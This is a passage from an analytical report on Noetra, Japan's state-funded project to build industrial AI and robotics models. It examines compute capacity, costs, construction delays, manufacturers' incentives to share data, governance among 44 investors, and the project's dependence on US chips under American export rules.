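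Video is the largest unknown. At 256 tokens per image and five images a second, an hour of video from one camera comes to 4.6 million tokens. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings would make less than half a trillion tokens, a small addition to the text. Ten million hours of video from the web would make 46 trillion tokens, more than all the text in the example above. Training the mixture of experts on them would take another 51 days on the Blackwell chips, or four days at the new centre. Developers can reduce the training time by using fewer images or compressing each one into fewer tokens. If a robot model skips too many images, though, it will miss brief events such as a casting slipping.

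Generating synthetic video for other companies could also use a lot of computing. But manufacturers can run the released weights on their own machines, so Noetra, unlike OpenAI, doesn't need to reserve most of its chips for answering customers' queries.

If final runs take a tenth of the available time, 4,000 Blackwell chips can train about one trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model a year, which matches METI's target for releases. With the same share, the new centre could train one dense trillion-parameter model a year, or about 13 of the mixture-of-experts models. The new centre therefore matters mainly because Noetra could make mistakes and still meet the target.

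### Next to the largest clusters

The new centre will be huge by Japanese standards. It will be at least 30 times as fast as AIST's ABCI 3.0 in 8-bit arithmetic, according to IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026). The chips' specifications suggest it will be nearer 40 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but only about 18 times as fast in 16-bit. IDC also calculates that the state's first-year investment equals more than half of Japan's 2025 market for AI infrastructure.

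Noetra's centre is small by American standards. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, was planned to reach about 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026, two years before Noetra's centre and with more than eight times its power. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the software company Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Blackwell chips for the campus. Together those chips would be about nine times as fast as Noetra's in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta also planned a one-gigawatt centre in Ohio for 2026.

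China's largest clusters are harder to compare, because their operators publish little and American export rules limit which chips they can buy. In September 2025 Huawei announced a cluster design with more than 520,000 of its own chips and 524 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, which would go on sale at the end of 2026. Noetra's centre would have 481 exaFLOPS with about a nineteenth as many chips. It is uncertain whether anyone has built the Huawei cluster at full size. If someone has, a Chinese company could use a slightly faster machine than Noetra's well over a year before Noetra's is ready.

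The gap with the United States will probably widen by 2028. Nscale, a British data-centre company, plans two gigawatts of gas-fired generation by the first half of that year for centres built to the same Vera Rubin design, according to an announcement carried by AAP. That is 14 times Noetra's 140 megawatts. Smaller countries are also building. In September Nvidia (2026) announced up to two gigawatts in Australia by 2027, spread over several companies. In South Korea, Nvidia is planning a 200-megawatt centre with the internet company NAVER and the investor Brookfield.

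Training runs are a more useful comparison than power, since a campus may serve many customers or hold older chips. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which was the largest known training run when the model came out in July 2025. Noetra's whole centre would need about 150 days to perform that many operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 71 days with the 8-bit assumption. In late 2028, Noetra could therefore match the largest known run of mid-2025 if it did almost nothing else for several months.

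The difference in spending is larger still. The ceiling of ¥1 trillion (about $6.3 billion) over five years is less than OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 alone. Meta told investors in January 2026 that it expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and servers. At that rate, it would spend Noetra's five-year budget in less than three weeks. SoftBank's parent is planning to spend on a scale similar to Meta's, according to Natter and Wade in *SoftBank’s Son says Ohio data centre to be US$500 bil project*.

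That rules out winning a race decided by the biggest training run, but Noetra could still build a good model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with a combined speed of about 2 exaFLOPS, less than a quarter of what SoftBank's 4,000 Blackwell chips offer, though it had excellent engineering and more experience as a team than Noetra has. A model for machines may also be limited by a shortage of recordings rather than chips. Nobody can buy a billion hours of force readings, so Meta's extra money helps less there than in chatbots.

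### What the hardware costs

Neither Nvidia nor Noetra has published a price. Tom's Hardware reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million per rack, or $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion for all 382. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per Rubin GPU, or roughly $1.5 billion for the GPUs alone.

The racks also need a network, storage, a building and electricity. Re-urbanization cites a survey by the consultancy Turner & Townsend that puts construction in Osaka at $17.15 per watt of computing equipment, the second-highest cost among 62 markets. If 110 of the 140 megawatts reach the computers and the rest goes mainly to cooling, a new building would cost about $1.9 billion. Converting the Sharp factory should be cheaper, so the low estimate in the table uses half that amount.

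| Item | Low, $ billion | High, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 racks | 1.9 | 2.7 | Quotations reported by Tom's Hardware |
| Network between racks, storage, spares | 0.4 | 0.5 | Assumed to be 20% of the racks |
| Building, power equipment, cooling | 0.9 | 1.9 | Turner & Townsend's rate; half of it for a conversion |
| Electricity to March 2031 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Assumed ¥20 per kilowatt-hour, at 70% and 100% of full power |
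| Total | 3.5 | 5.5 | |

The computing hardware in the first two rows would cost ¥365 billion to ¥510 billion, roughly a third to a half of the ¥1 trillion. With the building and electricity included, the centre would cost 56% to 87% of the total. If SoftBank pays for the conversion and charges rent, the programme would bear only part of that cost before 2031.

The original budget looks adequate for the plan. At the high estimate, it leaves only about ¥125 billion for everything else, but that would still pay for a good deal of research. Each year, a hundred engineers at ¥20 million each would cost ¥2 billion, and renting 4,000 Blackwell chips at $3 an hour per chip would cost about ¥17 billion.

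IDC thinks most of the first-year money goes to infrastructure, which fits these figures. The racks alone would cost about 80% to 110% of the ¥383.4 billion that NEDO made available for fiscal 2026. Construction begins only after that fiscal year ends, so Noetra would have to spend much of the money on deposits for chips or carry it over.

### Dearer memory

Memory prices can explain only part of the reported rise in the project's cost from ¥1 trillion to ¥1.8 trillion. Each rack has about 21 terabytes of fast memory on its GPUs and up to 54 terabytes attached to its CPUs, so 382 racks have about 28.5 million gigabytes. Each $10 increase in the price per gigabyte adds $285 million, around a tenth of the racks' price. Memory prices would have to rise by about $175 per gigabyte to account for the full ¥800 billion increase.

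The weaker yen makes Nvidia's products more expensive, but a 10% fall would add only about ¥30 billion to ¥43 billion to the price of the racks. The new estimate probably includes other things, such as higher building costs, a larger margin for Nvidia or more storage for video. It may also cover costs that the ¥1 trillion figure did not include.

If the state refuses to pay more, Noetra could buy fewer racks. With half the chips, training the dense model would take 72 days instead of 36, and training the mixture of experts would take less than six days. Noetra could therefore still train every model in its plan. A smaller centre would have less capacity for experiments and other companies' work, but would also need less electricity and less of the factory.

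Waiting could also lower the price, since memory makers are likely to add capacity eventually. But Noetra would be without its own centre for longer, and its timetable ends in March 2031.

### If the centre opens late

The Sakai site is already about three years behind its first schedule. In June 2024, SoftBank planned to have it fully operating in 2025, with 150 megawatts (SoftBank, 2024). By March 2025, Reuters was reporting a 2026 start. SoftBank now gives fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, for its 140-megawatt centre, while Noetra gives June 2028. This delay is a reason to doubt the latest date, although it is partly due to changes in the plans.

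Fourteen months of construction is fast. SoftBank's *Building for the AI Era* (2026), about its Tomakomai centre, gives the usual time for such a project as around five years. That includes finding land and power, which Sakai already has. KDDI finished its centre next door in ten months, which shows how much time reusing an old factory can save, but that centre is only a third of the size.

Chip supply is unlikely to delay Noetra. In July, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Nvidia was already increasing production and that four cloud companies had racks running. Electrical equipment is a bigger worry. According to *Re-urbanization*, data-centre operators in Osaka ranked getting enough power on time as their most serious problem, and also complained of long waits for transformers and emergency generators.

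The racks will also be getting old by June 2028, when other companies will have been using Rubin for about two years. Nvidia has published plans to release a faster version, Rubin Ultra, in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. The Rubin design should be reliable by then, and used or surplus racks may be cheap, but Noetra would be paying for the largest machine in Japan just as its chips stop being the latest. It would be better off with an order that lets it switch to newer chips within the same 140 megawatts.

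A delay would affect the multimodal model most. It is due by the end of fiscal 2028, at most ten months after the centre opens. A six-month delay would leave about four months for the large experiments, the final run and the tests. If the centre opened a year late, Noetra would have to train the model on rented chips. The final run, on 30 trillion tokens of text and 46 trillion of video, would take about 84 days on 4,000 Blackwell chips, so Noetra could still finish it. But it would have to choose the design after far fewer large experiments, and its engineers have less experience with this part of the plan than with any other.

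## Whether manufacturers will share their data and 44 investors can agree

Noetra's multimodal model needs recordings from real machines, such as vibration logs from milling machines, which few people post on the web. In March 2026 METI estimated that company data made up about 60% of all data circulating in the world and that more than a fifth of it came from manufacturing. By those figures, manufacturers hold at least about 12% of the world's data, though much of it is presumably repetitive, since machines often do the same work every day.

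### What a machine records

DMG Mori, a machine-tool maker and Noetra investor, is collecting such data with AIST in a project that GENIAC supports. According to NEDO's summaries of GENIAC's data projects, sensors on each machine will record motor current, temperature, and oil and air pressure up to 1,000 times a second. The machine's controller will provide the tool's position and speed, and inspectors will record each part's dimensions, its surface roughness and whether it passed. DMG Mori wants to collect at least 100 terabytes from about 1,000 machines at 100 companies over two years.

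That comes to 137 megabytes per machine per day. A single sensor recording two bytes per reading at the full rate, around the clock, would produce 173 megabytes. DMG Mori will therefore have to record most signals more slowly or keep only selected periods. It's hard to know which periods to keep, because a slight rise in current may look like noise until the tool breaks.

Raw logs also make poor training data. Suppose the camera above the crate of castings runs 0.4 seconds behind the arm's controller, and the arm moves at half a metre a second. Each picture then shows the gripper 20 centimetres from its logged position, and a model trained on both would learn to close the gripper in the wrong place. Someone has to align the clocks, mark which attempts succeeded, and discard recordings with missing frames. Someone also has to translate alarm codes, since alarm 12 might mean low coolant on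 one machine and an open door on another.

METI calls the result "AI-ready" data. In slides posted online by the agriculture ministry (MAFF), METI also lists security rules and continued monitoring among the tasks, and notes that the work requires shop-floor know-how. An outside data company can align clocks but may not know why an operator slowed the spindle at a particular moment.

Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and Fanuc, rival robot makers that all own shares in Noetra, are jointly recording touch, video and robot movement during delicate jobs such as plugging in connectors. They expect 18,000 hours of raw recordings to yield about 5,000 usable hours, or 28%. They say the typical yield for ordinary robot data without touch is 40%.

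Screening out confidential material can remove even more data. ELEMENTS, a Tokyo company, plans to gather 50,000 design documents and defect reports and 1,500 hours of recordings of skilled workers. It expects to have about 12,000 items after removing secrets, which it will triple with synthetic data.

### Two rivals and one model

Suppose machine-tool makers A and B have both invested in Noetra. A has worked out how to vary the spindle speed so that a thin gearbox housing doesn't vibrate during cutting. If Noetra trains a model on A's logs, an engineer at B could get A's method through normal use of the model, by describing a similar housing.

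To put invented numbers on it, say that each maker's data make the shared model worth ¥1 billion a year more to both of them, and that a maker loses ¥1.5 billion a year when its own methods reach its rival. A's annual result is then:

| | B shares | B keeps its data |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | +¥0.5 billion | −¥0.5 billion |
| A keeps its data | +¥1 billion | 0 |

A does ¥0.5 billion better by keeping its data, whatever B does, and B can make the same calculation. So both keep their data and end up with nothing, although both would have gained if they had both shared. What A might learn from B's secrets doesn't change A's choice, because A gets that benefit whether or not it shares.

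The real incentive to share is probably weaker. NEDO wants the weights available throughout Japan, so A could download the model, train it privately on its own logs, and get most of their benefit without showing them to anyone. A might then gain only ¥0.2 billion, instead of ¥1 billion, by adding its data to the shared model. To make sharing worthwhile, Noetra would have to reduce A's expected loss from leaks below ¥0.2 billion or pay A the difference.

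DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, all investors in Noetra, compete in this way. In its summary of the DMG Mori project, NEDO concedes that market forces won't bring rivals' data together, and uses this to justify a publicly funded neutral platform. But in September 2025 the German industrial company Siemens and several machine builders announced that they would pool data for AI, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens and Machine Builders Agree on Groundbreaking Data Alliance* (2025). One intended use is writing the programs that tell a machine tool how to cut a part. This is a much narrower job than Noetra's, so each member can more easily see what it would get and what it would give away.

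The machine-tool makers also can't hand over everything their machines record. The factory that bought a machine usually controls its logs, and may have promised a carmaker to keep the design of a part secret. Even if every machine-tool maker in Japan signed up, Noetra could still need permission from thousands of their customers.

### Ways to share less than everything

The safest arrangement is separate fine-tuning, in which Noetra trains the shared model on other data and each manufacturer adapts its own copy in-house. This protects the manufacturers' secrets, but it also keeps their factory data out of the shared model's training. If every manufacturer did this, Noetra would lose the advantage that Japanese factories are supposed to give it.

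*Federated training* is a compromise in which Noetra would send a copy of the model to each factory, which would train it on local data and return only the changes to the weights. If training on factory A's data raises one parameter by 0.3 and training on factory B's lowers it by 0.1, Noetra would average the two changes and raise the parameter by 0.1. The factories would keep their logs, but a skilled analyst can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the weight changes.

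The companies can hide their individual changes with random numbers that cancel out. A adds 5 and sends 5.3, B subtracts 5 and sends −5.1, and the sum is still 0.2. With only two companies, B can still find A's 0.3 by subtracting its own −0.1 from the total. With 40 companies, B would learn only the sum of the other 39 changes, unless some of the companies worked together.

Federated training also requires a lot of hardware at each factory. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 30-billion-parameter model needs 480 gigabytes, or at least six 80-gigabyte chips at every site. Each factory would send back 60 gigabytes of changes per round at two bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 200 such chips per factory, so nearly all factories would be unable to train one.

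Even if training were perfectly secret, the finished weights would still contain A's spindle trick. *Differential privacy*, which limits each record's effect on the model and adds random noise, can stop the model from reproducing one particular log. But if A used the trick on 10,000 housings, the model would still learn it unless Noetra treated all of A's data as a single record, and then the model would learn very little from A.

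| Remedy | What it protects | What can still get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning | Logs and methods | Almost nothing | The shared model doesn't improve |
| Federated training | Logs | Methods, through the finished weights | Chips at every factory |
| Differential privacy | Single records | Methods that appear in many records | A less accurate model |
| Synthetic data | Original recordings | Methods, if the imitation is good | Errors in the generated data |
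| Anonymisation | Names of companies and customers | Identity, if only one company makes such a part | Loss of useful detail |
| Access controls | Logs, from people without permission | Methods, through the finished weights | Administration, and trust in the holder |

Access controls are weaker at Noetra because many of its engineers are on loan from shareholders. An engineer could spend a year cleaning a rival's logs and then return to an employer that would benefit from knowing what was in them. Noetra can forbid engineers by contract from sharing what they learn and limit which data each of them sees, but with about 100 developers, it can't restrict access very much before the work suffers.

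A contract could also keep A's data out of the weights that Noetra releases to everyone and reserve a better version of the model for contributors. That would give A a reason to share, but it fits badly with NEDO's plan for a model that a wide range of Japanese businesses can use.

### What the investors have promised

No investor appears to have publicly committed a specific amount of data to Noetra. OMRON (2026), a sensor and controls maker, comes closest, having announced its participation under a headline about strengthening industrial AI "by Integrating Field Data", but the headline expresses an intention and gives no quantity. *Investment in Noetra Corp. to Support the Development of a Japan-Developed Multimodal* (2026) describes Fanuc's share purchase as an investment in a core technology for robots. GENIAC reports that a METI official presented "partner companies for training data"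 at the July launch, but doesn't name them.

Noetra doesn't appear to have published its safeguards either. NEDO's project summary lists protecting industrial field data as one reason for having a Japanese model, but doesn't describe how to protect it. A manufacturer's lawyers would want to know where Noetra stores the data, which engineers can open it, whether the manufacturer can withdraw it later, and what happens to any model already trained on it. Withdrawal is especially difficult because deleting the data doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

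The firmest commitments to share data come through GENIAC, where the state helps to pay. Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki and DMG Mori have promised data there and chosen safeguards, mostly anonymisation and access controls. AIST will hold DMG Mori's data as a neutral party, develop ways to search it without revealing it, and screen applicants for the restricted part of the collection. The three robot makers will vary access by who is asking and why, and sell the data in separate packages for each use.

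DMG Mori and the construction-machinery maker Komatsu, which runs a similar project with AIST, both divide their data into a "cooperative" area, from which they will release anonymised data, and a "competitive" area, where they will keep anything that may contain secrets. This should satisfy the lawyers. But A may then share its logs of ordinary cutting and withhold the spindle trick, so Noetra could receive a great deal of data about things that every maker already knows.

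Such data would still be useful, because it is scarce and a robot that has never handled a casting can learn a lot from ordinary successes and failures. The problem is bigger for a model meant to capture the skill of Japan's best factories, because that skill is what the factories have most reason to keep to themselves.

### Paying for data with public money

NEDO lists nine GENIAC projects for building datasets. The six below involve recordings or machine data that could help train robots or run factories. The other three cover factory documents and skilled workers (the ELEMENTS project), robotic surgery, and inspection of roads, bridges and sewers.

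| Project leader | What it records | Planned supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki, with Yaskawa and Fanuc | Touch, video and robot movement | 5,000 hours |
| STATION Ai | Factory workers' heads and hands, and matching robot movements | 10,000 hours |
| AI Robot Association | Robots working in homes and mock homes | 13,000 hours |
| Bears, a housekeeping company | What cleaners see, hear and say in customers' homes | 10,125 hours |
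| DMG Mori | Machine tools | At least 100 terabytes |
| Komatsu | Production plans and what actually happened, at ten or more factories | About 300 gigabytes |

The four sets of recordings add up to about 38,000 hours. Xiaomi had more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects for a single robot model. The Japanese recordings are more detailed in places, particularly on touch, but only 15,000 hours concern factories, and only 7,000 of those show robots.

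Several of the projects must supply data to FRONTia, so Noetra will get some even if its shareholders volunteer none, but it can't use much of it soon. The robot makers' project takes a year, and DMG Mori's two years of recording will probably end around mid-2028, when Noetra's computing centre is due to open. That is early enough for the multimodal model due by March 2029, but too late for the language and reasoning model.

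Some of this won't give Japan much of an advantage over other countries. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) will put its home recordings on Hugging Face, an American website where developers anywhere can download them. STATION Ai, a SoftBank subsidiary that runs a startup centre in Nagoya, is working with the American data company Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Scale AI is experienced and may well help STATION Ai get better data, but it's an odd partner for a programme meant to keep industrial knowledge in Japan.

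AIRoA has also run a larger project, a state data platform for robot models, since fiscal 2025, according to METI (2026). *Japan's NEDO commissions AIRoA to build data platform for robot foundation models* (Chiang and Chan) reports that NEDO entrusted the association with the work. Like Noetra, AIRoA therefore doesn't have to raise matching funds from its members.

AIRoA aims to collect one million hours of operating data from hundreds of humanoid robots, according to one of its job advertisements. Three hundred robots, each working eight hours a day on 250 days a year, would take about 20 months to produce that much. By this year AIRoA had 80,000 hours of robot data, of which it had cleaned 18,000. If the same share of a million hours proved usable, it would have 225,000 usable hours, though it may still have some of the 80,000 left to clean.

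Unlike Noetra, AIRoA has a rule that makes companies give something back. In May, METI and NEDO offered about ¥24 billion in grants for models that control robots. Winners have to supply AIRoA with recordings from real workplaces, report how well its general robot model performed there, and pass their results on to FRONTia. This avoids the problem of A and B, since a company that won't share doesn't get the grant.

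NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）実施予定先一覧* lists SB Intuitions, KDDI and Preferred Networks among the winners. Another winner, Atom, plans to have 10,000 hours of data from 30 humanoid robots by August 2027 and 150,000 hours from 200 robots by September 2029, according to NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*. If Atom meets that plan and shares most of the recordings, it could supply about four times as many hours as the four projects in the table.

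The grant rules include precautions against leaks to foreign countries. Companies that use foreign-made robots have to explain how they will stop the robots from sending recordings out, for instance by using a closed network. METI's example of good practice includes scanning for hidden radio signals and scrapping a broken robot if the company can't repair it in-house. These measures don't protect a manufacturer's data from a Japanese rival that helped to build the model.

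Another nine GENIAC projects develop methods for preparing data. In one of them, Stockmark is building an AI agent that interviews workers about knowledge they have never written down, according to NEDO's *「ポスト 5G 情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／製造業データ等の AI-Ready 化に関する研究開発（GENIAC）」実施予定先一覧*. Such tools could make sharing data cheaper, but they don't reduce the risk to A of sharing it.

### A model "optimal for no one"

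In August 2026 Shinya Kato of the market researcher IDC argued that investors who hand over confidential data will expect something in return. One will want the model tuned to its own products, another will want its industry to come first, and by trying to satisfy them all, Noetra could produce a model that is "optimal for no one". Kato thinks Noetra has the technical ability it needs, and that the real test is whether it can avoid trying to satisfy every investor.

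If each of the 44 investors wanted 5% of the training data to come from its own field, they would need 220%. Dividing the data equally might do little harm, though, because variety tends to help robot models, and training on parcels may help a robot handle castings. Design decisions are harder to divide. A robot maker wants a small, quick model, an insurer wants one that can process long documents, and a drugmaker may want one that can analyze molecules. Each extra ability takes engineers and computing time away from the others.

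Noetra needs its investors' data and engineers far more than their money, and the investors can withhold both without a vote. They paid about ¥23 million each on average, and four core companies hold the largest shares, so most investors have too small a stake to give Noetra orders. A stake that small also gives a company little reason to risk its secrets.

The four core companies could settle disputes among themselves and leave the other 40 to accept the result. That would be quicker, but the four also want different things. Honda needs a model for vehicles and robots, while Sony has mentioned entertainment and semiconductors. None of the four makes machine tools, so an arrangement that suits them might not suit the companies with the most relevant factory data.

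NEDO's stage gates are a better defence. Outside experts judge the model against targets that the shareholders don't set, and Noetra can tell an insistent investor that the next payment depends on meeting those targets. But the gates can't make anyone share data. METI's 80% target for use of the model also gives Noetra a reason to please as many industries as possible.

The best reply to Kato is that each company is supposed to adapt the foundation model, so it doesn't have to be optimal for any of them. Noetra needs to build only the abilities that most of them share and can leave work on molecules to the drugmaker. Kato suggests looking at what Noetra leaves out of its first model. That is a good test, and Noetra could make it easier to apply by publishing a list of the requests it turned down.

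### Two earlier consortia

Japan has brought rival manufacturers together before. From 1976 to 1980 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked with the trade ministry on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting far more components on a chip. The project cost about ¥70 billion, of which the state paid roughly ¥30 billion. About 100 researchers worked in a joint laboratory under Yasuo Tarui, who came from a state institute that is now part of AIST.

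The joint laboratory worked on techniques that all five companies needed but didn't sell, such as ways to draw finer patterns on silicon. The companies designed their memory chips separately and spent most of the money in their own laboratories. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies led the world in memory chips. Historians disagree about how much the project contributed to that lead, since the companies were also investing heavily on their own, but it did help create a Japanese chip-making equipment industry.

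The Fifth Generation computer project, which the ministry began in 1982, went less well. Researchers on loan from the main computer makers spent about ten years and more than ¥50 billion of public money on computers designed for logical inference, using many processors at once. They built working prototypes and trained a generation of computer scientists. But ordinary computers had meanwhile become so much faster that hardly anyone wanted the special ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, with little effect.

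Noetra's funding looks more like the Fifth Generation's. The state pays for the development, the engineers are on loan, and everyone in Japan gets the result whether or not they helped. Its technology is less risky, though, because Noetra uses the same chips and broadly the same methods as its foreign competitors, and NEDO can revise the targets every year. The Fifth Generation's researchers committed early to a style of programming that the rest of the industry didn't adopt.

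The VLSI project is a better guide to sharing. Its members pooled research on common tools and kept their products separate, much as DMG Mori and Komatsu want to separate cooperative from competitive data. But the project's five chip makers created new knowledge together in a laboratory, while Noetra needs its 44 investors to reveal what they already know. The chip makers could also agree on what to research because they all wanted to make the same kind of chip. Noetra's investors include a steelmaker, an insurer and a robot maker, which have no such product in common.

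The state has also dealt with this problem more recently. *「Connected Industries 推進のための協調領域データ共有・AI システム開発促進事業」事後評価報告書* (2023) is NEDO's assessment of an earlier programme it ran to help companies share data in cooperative areas and build AI on it. Three years later, NEDO still described manufacturers' data as locked up inside separate companies.

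## How much independence the project buys

If the project succeeds, a Japanese factory will be able to run a capable model for years without any foreign company's permission, but Noetra will still need American chips to build the next model. Independence is a matter of degree because different companies control different parts of the project, and a foreign government could withdraw some parts without affecting the others.

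### Seven layers

| Layer | Who controls it under the plan | If the foreign side withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them and TSMC makes them in Taiwan; a Japanese owner will hold the ones at the centre | Installed chips keep working, but no more arrive |
| Networking and software | Nvidia | Installed equipment and programs keep working, without repairs or updates |
| Data centre | Noetra, very probably in SoftBank's building | Little changes once it is running |
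| Training data | Manufacturers for factory recordings; nobody in particular for web text | Noetra keeps the copies it has |
| Weights | Noetra and NEDO | Existing copies keep working |
| Right to change and run the model | NEDO, through the licence | Nothing changes, unless Noetra started from a foreign model with a restrictive licence |
| Skilled people | The companies and institutes that lend them | AIST loses some research partners |

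According to its July announcement, Nvidia is providing not only the GPUs but also the CPUs, the network, the processors that manage network traffic, and the reference design for the whole centre. Noetra could buy from another chip designer, such as AMD, but its engineers would have to rework much of their training software. Switching to AMD would protect Noetra against a price rise by Nvidia but not against US government restrictions, because AMD is also American.

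Foxconn would be easier to replace. Tu expects the Taiwanese company to help with the infrastructure, but several Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, can also install servers. Data in Sakai is also less exposed to foreign law. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction wherever they store it, and theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty Just Grew a Body* lists this power among the reasons for a Japanese system. Nvidia sells the machines but doesn't hold the data on them, so the act matters mainly if Noetra or its users put their data on an American cloud.

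Skilled people are the layer a foreign competitor could most easily take. IDC points out that the project is led by some of the few people in Japan who can build a foundation model from scratch. Noetra could carry on if Oxford and Cambridge left AIST's research track. Losing 20 of its about 100 engineers to an American laboratory would be much worse, and that could happen without any export restrictions.

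### Models instead of chips

Critics say that Japan has only moved its dependence from models to chips. The Next Web wrote that Japan has handed "the entire stack to a single American vendor" and is renting the silicon. However, *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) reports a purchase, so Nvidia can't take the chips back, although it is unclear which Japanese body will own them.

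Shinya Kato of IDC thinks the project lies somewhere between independence and subordination, because Nvidia leads in computing while Japan tries to keep the factory data and the models. In Kato's view, both the praise for an all-Japanese achievement and the criticism of dependence on one vendor overlook this. Kato also warns that using Nvidia's technology could deepen the dependence. That seems likely, because every training program that Noetra's engineers write for Nvidia's chips makes it more expensive to switch to another supplier. Robot makers that choose Nvidia's Jetson computers and GR00T model will have the same problem with their products.

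theCUBE Research accepts the dependence on Nvidia as "an asterisk" and argues that control is worth a higher price. The article's author, Amit Eyal Govrin, runs a company that sells customers control over their AI, so this view suits the business. Govrin's example is also a poor one. Sakana AI's Fugu reportedly costs up to five times as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and is about 4.5 times slower, but Fugu picks among several models, some of them foreign. Its price shows little about what a model like Noetra's would cost to run.

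### American export rules in late 2026

Japanese companies can generally buy Rubin chips without an American licence. The exceptions are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, put new rules on advanced chips into force on 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS restored the licence requirement for three existing groups of countries and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Japan is not among the countries covered.

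The rules do limit whom a Japanese data centre can serve. A licence is now necessary for chips in a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. BIS measures this in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For a Rubin GPU in 8-bit arithmetic, that gives:

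17,500 × 8 = 140,000

The threshold is 12 million, or about 86 such chips. Each of the centre's 382 racks has 72. If SoftBank rented two racks at Sakai to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese robot maker, the deal would need American approval, even if the chips had been in Japan for years. BIS also combines the totals of data centres that share work over a network. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so Noetra has good reason to care who else rents from SoftBank.

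The United States can set such conditions because it claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, including those from Taiwan. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the claim's worldwide scope.

A ban on exports to Japan would run against current American policy. BIS's statement on the new rules (2026) said that the United States wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. But the policy changes often. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced worldwide chip licensing in January 2025. The next administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the framework, but didn't formally remove most of it until this November. Jensen Huang, who backed Noetra in person at the July launch, also resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week before the new rules took effect, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce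 closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

The 2025 framework also required a licence for the weights of certain advanced closed models, and BIS meant this to cover weights trained abroad on American chips. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, so Noetra's model could have fallen into this category, although companies from Japan and other close allies had broad exemptions. BIS has now removed the category, but a later administration could bring it back.

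### If new chips stop in 2029

Suppose Noetra's centre opens on time in June 2028, and the United States stops exporting new AI chips to Japan on 1 January 2029. The robot arm at the gearbox plant would keep lifting castings, because the model's weights and the computer that runs them are both in the building.

A plant that rents an American model would also keep running under the chip ban, since its model runs on servers with plenty of chips. It would stop only if Washington cut off access to models too, as it did in June 2026. Defenders of the project are therefore assuming both bans when they say that owned chips and weights survive a cut-off while a rented model stops. That assumption is reasonable for a serious dispute, but the ban on model access would be enough to stop the plant by itself.

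Noetra's centre would shrink slowly. In the Meta training run that had 419 unexpected interruptions, 220 came from faulty GPUs or their memory. If every one of those had cost Meta a chip, it would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. That is pessimistic, because many chips work again after a restart. At this rate and with no spares, Noetra would have the following number left at the end of March 2031:

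27,500 × 0.91^2.25 ≈ 22,200 chips

Training a dense trillion-parameter model would then take about 45 days instead of 36. Noetra could also stockpile spares. A year's supply at the pessimistic rate is about 2,500 chips, or around $140 million at Morgan Stanley's estimate of $55,000 each. Noetra would need spare switches and cooling pumps as well, or it could strip some racks to repair others.

Servicing and software are less certain. Installed programs would keep running, but without security updates or help from Nvidia's engineers. The American government also seems to think it could go further. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules didn't have to stop using or servicing their chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) adds that this holds "until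 further notice".

American officials can't switch off servers in Sakai, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. But the United States could penalise a company that ignored an order to stop using the chips. SoftBank would find it very hard to refuse such an order because its parent has tens of billions of dollars invested in America.

The critics are right about later models. If leading foreign developers only doubled the computing in their largest training runs each year, they would use nearly five times as much by March 2031, while Noetra would have a fifth less. Japan would also have trouble building up the rest of its robot industry. The government wants about 10 million AI robots by 2040, and each needs a computer. The small computers inside robots are much slower than data-centre chips, so a ban on those chips might not cover them, but a robot maker couldn't count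 on that.

A ban in 2027 would do far more harm than one in 2029 because it would come before the racks arrive, leaving Noetra with a half-built centre and no Rubin chips. Noetra would have to rely on the older chips that SoftBank and others already own. The state can do little to reduce this risk except take delivery early.

A downloaded foreign model would protect the gearbox plant just as well in 2029, since its weights would also keep working. Noetra adds a team that knows how its own model was made and still has 22,000 chips to improve it with. That is useful, particularly if free foreign releases end at the same time, but it's a narrower benefit than keeping the factories running.

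### Japanese chips before 2031

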